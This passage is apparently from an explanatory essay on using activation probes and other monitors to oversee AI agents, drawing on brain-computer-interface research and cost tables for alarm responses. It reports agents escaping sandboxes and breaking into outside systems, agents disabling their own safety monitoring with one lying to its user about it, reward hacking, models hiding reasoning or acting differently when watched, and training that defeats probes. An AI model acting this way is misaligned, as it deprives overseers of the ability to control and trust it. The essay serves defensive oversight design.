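Most BCI users want the decoder to succeed. T5's corrections to his cursor, for example, helped the software learn what he had intended. The monkeys that mastered a shuffled decoder also worked to make their activity readable, because they wanted the reward. Training that rewards low monitor scores reverses this incentive. If a model does something harmful and the probe misses it, the training reinforces the activations that led to the miss.

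A few BCI experiments come closer to this situation. In the pedal game, players gained from beating the computer, but they did no better after the researchers told them about the computer and asked them to be unpredictable. The game tested only ten people in a single session. They might have done better with more practice and direct feedback on the classifier's score, as the monkeys did when they had several days to learn new patterns.

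That result gives little reason to trust a probe during training. The players could change their brain activity only through their own efforts, and they had to work out from occasional red lights what the classifier was detecting. Training, by contrast, directly adjusts a model's weights to lower the probe's score. In the ETH study, 50 training steps were enough to defeat a frozen probe, although new probes could still find the information.

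The difference also affects how errors are discovered. A BCI user who sees the wrong letter can delete it, which gives the software a signal that it made a mistake. When a probe misses a harmful call, the agent carries on and the miss may go unnoticed. The operator has to look for such misses in the harness's records, which remain a fair check only if the developer does not also train the model to make them look good.

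## What should happen when the monitor fires?

According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. For an alarm about an agent's next call, the harness could:

- log the call for someone to look at later
- hold the call while a second monitor checks it
- ask a person to approve it
- block the call and tell the agent why
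- end the session
- move to a safe state, for example by restoring a database from a backup

Some of these make a false alarm far more expensive than others. At the 1.7% rate of Sarfati's probe, 100,000 harmless calls would produce 1,700 false alarms. Suppose that a second monitor takes two seconds per alarm, a person takes one minute, and a session has 21 calls:

| Response | Cost of the 1,700 false alarms | Effect on a harmful call |
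|---|---|---|
| Log | Time to read the log | The call runs |
| Hold for a second check | 57 minutes of delay | Stopped if the second monitor agrees |
| Ask a person | 28 hours of staff time, plus waiting | Stopped if the person notices the harm |
| Block and explain | 1,700 calls that the agent has to replace | Stopped, but the agent may try another way |
| End the session | About 1,440 of 4,762 sessions lost | Stopped, along with any later attempts |
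| Move to a safe state | Varies, and may include undoing good work | Stopped, and earlier damage may be repaired |

Logging tolerates the most false alarms, but it helps only if someone reads the log before the harm is complete. Sometimes there is plenty of time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert alone might therefore have given the team enough time to prevent it, although the estimate is OpenAI's own and was made after the event.

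### A threshold for each response

The rule for setting a threshold by cost works for any response, not just a halt. Since each response has its own cost, each should have its own threshold. Suppose that a harmful overwrite destroys a month's work, or about 10,000 working minutes, and that one call in 10,000 is harmful. If the probe's scores are well calibrated apart from the correction for rare harm, the thresholds are:

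| Response | Cost if needless | Lowest odds of harm that justify it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for a second check | 2 seconds | 1 to 300,000 | −3.4 |
| Ask a person | 5 minutes, with waiting | 1 to 2,000 | 1.6 |
| End the session | 1 hour of lost work | 1 to 170 | 4.1 |

The successful Sphinx overwrite scored 3.63, so the harness would refer it to a person but would not end the session. The table compares each response with doing nothing, but ending the session is worth its added drawbacks only if it prevents harm that a milder response would let through.

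The main harm of that kind comes from an agent that keeps trying after a block. An operator can deal with this by ending the session only after several alarms. Suppose the harness blocks every flagged call, and an agent tries up to ten different ways to make a forbidden change. With Sarfati's error rates, and assuming that errors are independent, the results would be:

| Session ends after | Harmless sessions ended | Chance that the forbidden change gets through |
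|---|---|---|
| The first alarm | 30% | 6% |
| The second alarm | 5% | 12% |
| The third alarm | 0.5% | 17% |
| No number of alarms | 0% | 47% |

Waiting for a second alarm saves most of the harmless sessions but doubles the risk from a persistent agent. False alarms probably cluster in the same sessions, so more harmless sessions would reach a second or third alarm than the table shows.

When the harness blocks an action, it should tell the agent which rule applies but not what the probe detected. If a cooperative agent learns, for example, that the task does not allow changes to existing files, it can look for another solution. Reporting what the probe detected would give away information about what the probe might miss.

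### When halting does harm

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave things worse than letting it finish or never letting it start. Suppose an agent is migrating an online shop's customer addresses from one database table to another, using a script that copies each address to the new table and deletes it from the old one. If the harness kills the script after 60,000 of 100,000 customers, the old version of the website cannot find 60,000 addresses and the new version cannot find the other 40,000. Orders fail until someone completes the migration or reverses it.

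Databases can prevent this with a transaction, which groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the script runs inside a transaction, the harness can kill it safely at any point before the end. But the transaction does not cover the website's code, which the agent may update in a later call. If the harness allows the call that moves the addresses but blocks the one that updates the website, the site will look for addresses in a table that is now empty.

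A false alarm could also stop a repair. An agent that notices a broken migration may try to restore the old files from a backup. Restoring them overwrites many existing files, which is what Sarfati's probe detects.

Someone therefore has to define a safe state before the work starts. For an edited file it may be the previous version, and for the shop it may be a maintenance page while an engineer finishes the migration. The harness can also request approval for the whole migration before the first step, then halt it only at points where the system works. But the agent could do something different once it has permission, so the probe should keep scoring the later calls, with an engineer on hand to deal with any alarm.

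Blankertz and colleagues warn against triggering critical actions from predicted intentions. Their warning applies to killing a running script or cutting a robot's power almost as strongly as it does to automatic braking, because these halts have consequences of their own. It does not apply to holding a call, because the harness can still release it.

Even with a simple block, the prediction could be premature, since the agent might have gone on to write a harmless command. An early score is a good reason to start a slower check. If the harness can wait, it should block the call only after the command is complete.

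### Confirmation, veto and error signals in BCIs

BCI designers can reduce the harm from false detections by asking the user to confirm. In the click speller that Candrea and colleagues tested, a false click occurred about once every ten minutes under the looser rule. The device could require a second click within five seconds before doing anything important. If false clicks were independent, two would occur that close together only about once every 20 hours. Confirming would add a few seconds of delay and cause slightly more missed commands, because the device would detect both intended clicks 95.6% of the time, compared with 97.8% for one.

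A BCI user can confirm a command because the device is supposed to do what the user wants. An agent's confirmation is much less useful, because it may show that a command was not a slip, but whether the command is acceptable depends on what the operator wants. The confirmation therefore has to come from the operator or from a monitor that applies the operator's rules.

A speech device's equivalent of a confirmation step is to show the decoded sentence and speak it only if the user does not veto it. In *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, Maslen and Rainey (2020) explain why accurate decoding may not be enough. People often start to speak with "hazy intentions", knowing that they want to disagree, for example, but choosing the words as they go. The user may then have no finished sentence in mind to compare with the device's output. The device's language model fills some of the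 gaps, so part of the sentence comes from the machine.

Maslen and Rainey therefore distinguish accuracy and control from ownership, meaning that the user endorses the content. A veto suits ownership because people can reject a sentence even if they could not have specified the right one beforehand. Instructions to an agent are often similarly vague. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a bug may have no opinion about a settings file until the agent is about to change it. The harness's approval prompt should show what the call would change, because the engineer has to judge the result rather than remember an instruction.

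In the same paper, Maslen and Rainey argue that choosing the goal matters most with a movement BCI. Someone who wants a cup of coffee may not care how the robotic arm gets to it. With speech, control over the process matters more, because people express themselves partly through their choice of words. Maslen and Rainey accept that a speech device may have to be less automated, and so less efficient, to preserve this control. By analogy, an operator who cares only about an agent's result could let it choose its own commands inside a sandbox and review the outcome. On live systems, where the steps themselves can do damage, the operator needs a say over individual steps.

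A BCI can also detect that a person has noticed a mistake, because the brain produces a characteristic error signal that scalp electrodes can record. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017), people watched a robot choose between two objects. When the system detected an error signal, the robot switched to the other object. If the system misread the person, the robot's response was a new mistake, which could produce a second error signal. Using this second signal greatly improved the classification.

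This kind of correction requires the person only to watch. It works when a wrong choice can still be reversed after the robot has begun to move. It would be much less useful for an agent that sends emails, or for one that works faster than anyone can follow. Most operators will need a correction that does not depend on a person watching at the right moment.

### Exact checks

Some rules are simple enough for ordinary software to enforce exactly. In Sarfati's read-only tasks, the harness could have write-protected the existing files, so that the operating system blocked any attempt to change them. Provided the agent could not remove the write protection, a probe would add little further protection against overwrites, and its false alarms would still interrupt the agent.

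When the agent needs to edit some files, the operator can protect the others and take a snapshot of those it may edit. The snapshot makes damage quicker to undo, though it doesn't prevent it. If restoring a file takes ten minutes instead of a month, a question that takes five minutes of a person's time is worth asking only when the chance of harm is above one in three. The operator could then log most alarms about those files instead of asking someone.

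Restoring a snapshot cannot undo the leak of a document, and write protection cannot separate harmful edits from good ones in a file the agent is allowed to change. Learned monitors are most useful in these cases, where the damage is permanent or the rule depends on what an action means.

AISI combined access limits with monitoring after an incident of its own. In August 2026 it reported that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task they had been given. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests. By October it could resume most of its testing. Tighter access reduces what an agent can do even when every monitor misses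 the attempt.

### Monitors that read commands and reasoning

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

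This advantage may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) uses AISI's pre-release model tests to track several properties that make agents easy to monitor. Many were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

One of these properties is that a model needs to write down its reasoning to solve hard problems. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten work could also plan a harmful action without revealing it in its written reasoning, although the mathematics test does not show that any model has done so.

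In AISI's tests, recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their written reasoning when told to. They still struggled to keep this up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI only tested models that were explicitly told to omit something, so the results don't show how often models do this in normal use.

In a third test, agents tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32%.

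The 45% figure excludes the 64% of test runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part. Counting those, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model AISI tested was also a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

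Models also sometimes behave differently when they suspect that someone is watching. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Operators who tell agents about a reasoning monitor may therefore have less reasoning to monitor.

AISI had already warned in May 2026 that much of today's oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken. Introducing the report, Taylor wrote that it recommends investing in emerging oversight techniques as fallbacks. Activation monitors are a natural candidate because they don't need the model to write anything down. But AISI's figures concern text and actions, so although they show a growing need for another source of evidence, they don't show that probes can provide it. More unwritten reasoning could also make activations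 harder to interpret.

### Probes as one layer among several

Goodfire has also tested probes for reward hacking. The company's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three open-weight models and three agent benchmarks. The researchers found a direction in the activations by comparing averages over simple, artificial code examples. Internet text that strongly activated this direction included passages about computers built to do well on speed tests and about an AI system that hid information to cheat at its task.

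These passages support Goodfire's view that the direction represents something like cheating. They also show that text about cheating can activate it, so a monitor based on this direction alone might fire when an agent only reads about cheating. Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning missed, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data.

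Part of the company's case for probes is that checking every output with a second language model is slow and prohibitively expensive. As an example of the scale involved, it cites an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. A probe, by contrast, adds very little computation.

When the behaviour is this common, the number of correct alarms is a bigger problem than the false ones. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking, about 98% of the alarms from a monitor with the error rates of Sarfati's probe would be correct, but ending every flagged session would stop nearly half of the work. Goodfire suggests pausing runs to stop hacks in progress, and using the alarms to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage hacking. Developers can then repair those tasks before they train the model further, which also avoids training the model against the probe.

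OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0 of the company's internal monitoring. The next steps are a language-model reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI checks the system against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. The system is a longer version of the cascades that reduce false alarms, with more effort spent on the cases that remain.

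A cascade can overlook what the probe misses, unless later stages also check a random sample of unflagged calls. If reviewers checked 1% of those calls, they would see few of the misses, but over many calls they could estimate how common misses are. Random checks can also help an operator notice when a model update lowers the catch rate.

### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during internal coding tasks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told its user that it had not weakened them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also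 seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The company suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. It is working to make monitoring harder to disable and is developing tests for whether models tend to evade it.

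An operator can draw a design rule from this without settling the agents' motives. An agent that edits software may change a monitor simply because it thinks the task calls for it. The monitor should therefore run where the agent has no permission to change it, its threshold or its alerts. If the monitor's verdicts stop arriving, the harness should refuse to run the agent's calls, at least those that cannot be undone. The operator should also check the monitor's condition directly, since the agent's account of it may be false.

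An activation monitor has the advantage that it can run in the software that computes the model's output, which an agent normally cannot reach through its tools. But this protection depends on the agent's permissions, and an agent whose job is to maintain that software could switch off the monitor as easily as any other program.

### Who can run an activation monitor

Whoever runs the monitor needs access to the model's activations while the agent is working. Anyone with enough hardware can get this access for a model with downloadable weights, so independent researchers have mostly studied these models. For a closed model, the developer controls access. A company that uses the model through an API usually receives only text, so it can hold the agent's tool calls in its own harness but cannot compute a probe's score.

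Such a company would need the developer to run the probe. But the developer may not know what the customer's agent is allowed to do, and a score for "about to overwrite a file" doesn't show whether the overwrite is permitted. The developer could send the score with each tool call, and the customer's harness could combine it with the rules for that task. The developer would also have to tell the customer when the model changed, because an update can make the threshold wrong.

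Access matters after an incident too. Henry describes how investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the July break-in. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out forgeries that were harder to detect. It also had no way to query the main model involved.

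Stored activations would have given investigators a second record. For a model like Sarfati's, saving one layer's 4,096 numbers at each tool call would take about 8 kilobytes, or less than a gigabyte for 100,000 calls. Investigators could then run new probes on the activations saved from old actions, even if the model was no longer available. The records would have to be stored where the agents could not change them.

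Outsiders also need a way to check a developer's claims about its monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the company. They would test whether the monitors cover every internal use of the company's agents, would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and can themselves be trusted. A first pilot with OpenAI has been announced. Such evaluators could also measure an activation monitor's catch rate and false-positive rate on the developer's own models, which nobody outside the company can do.
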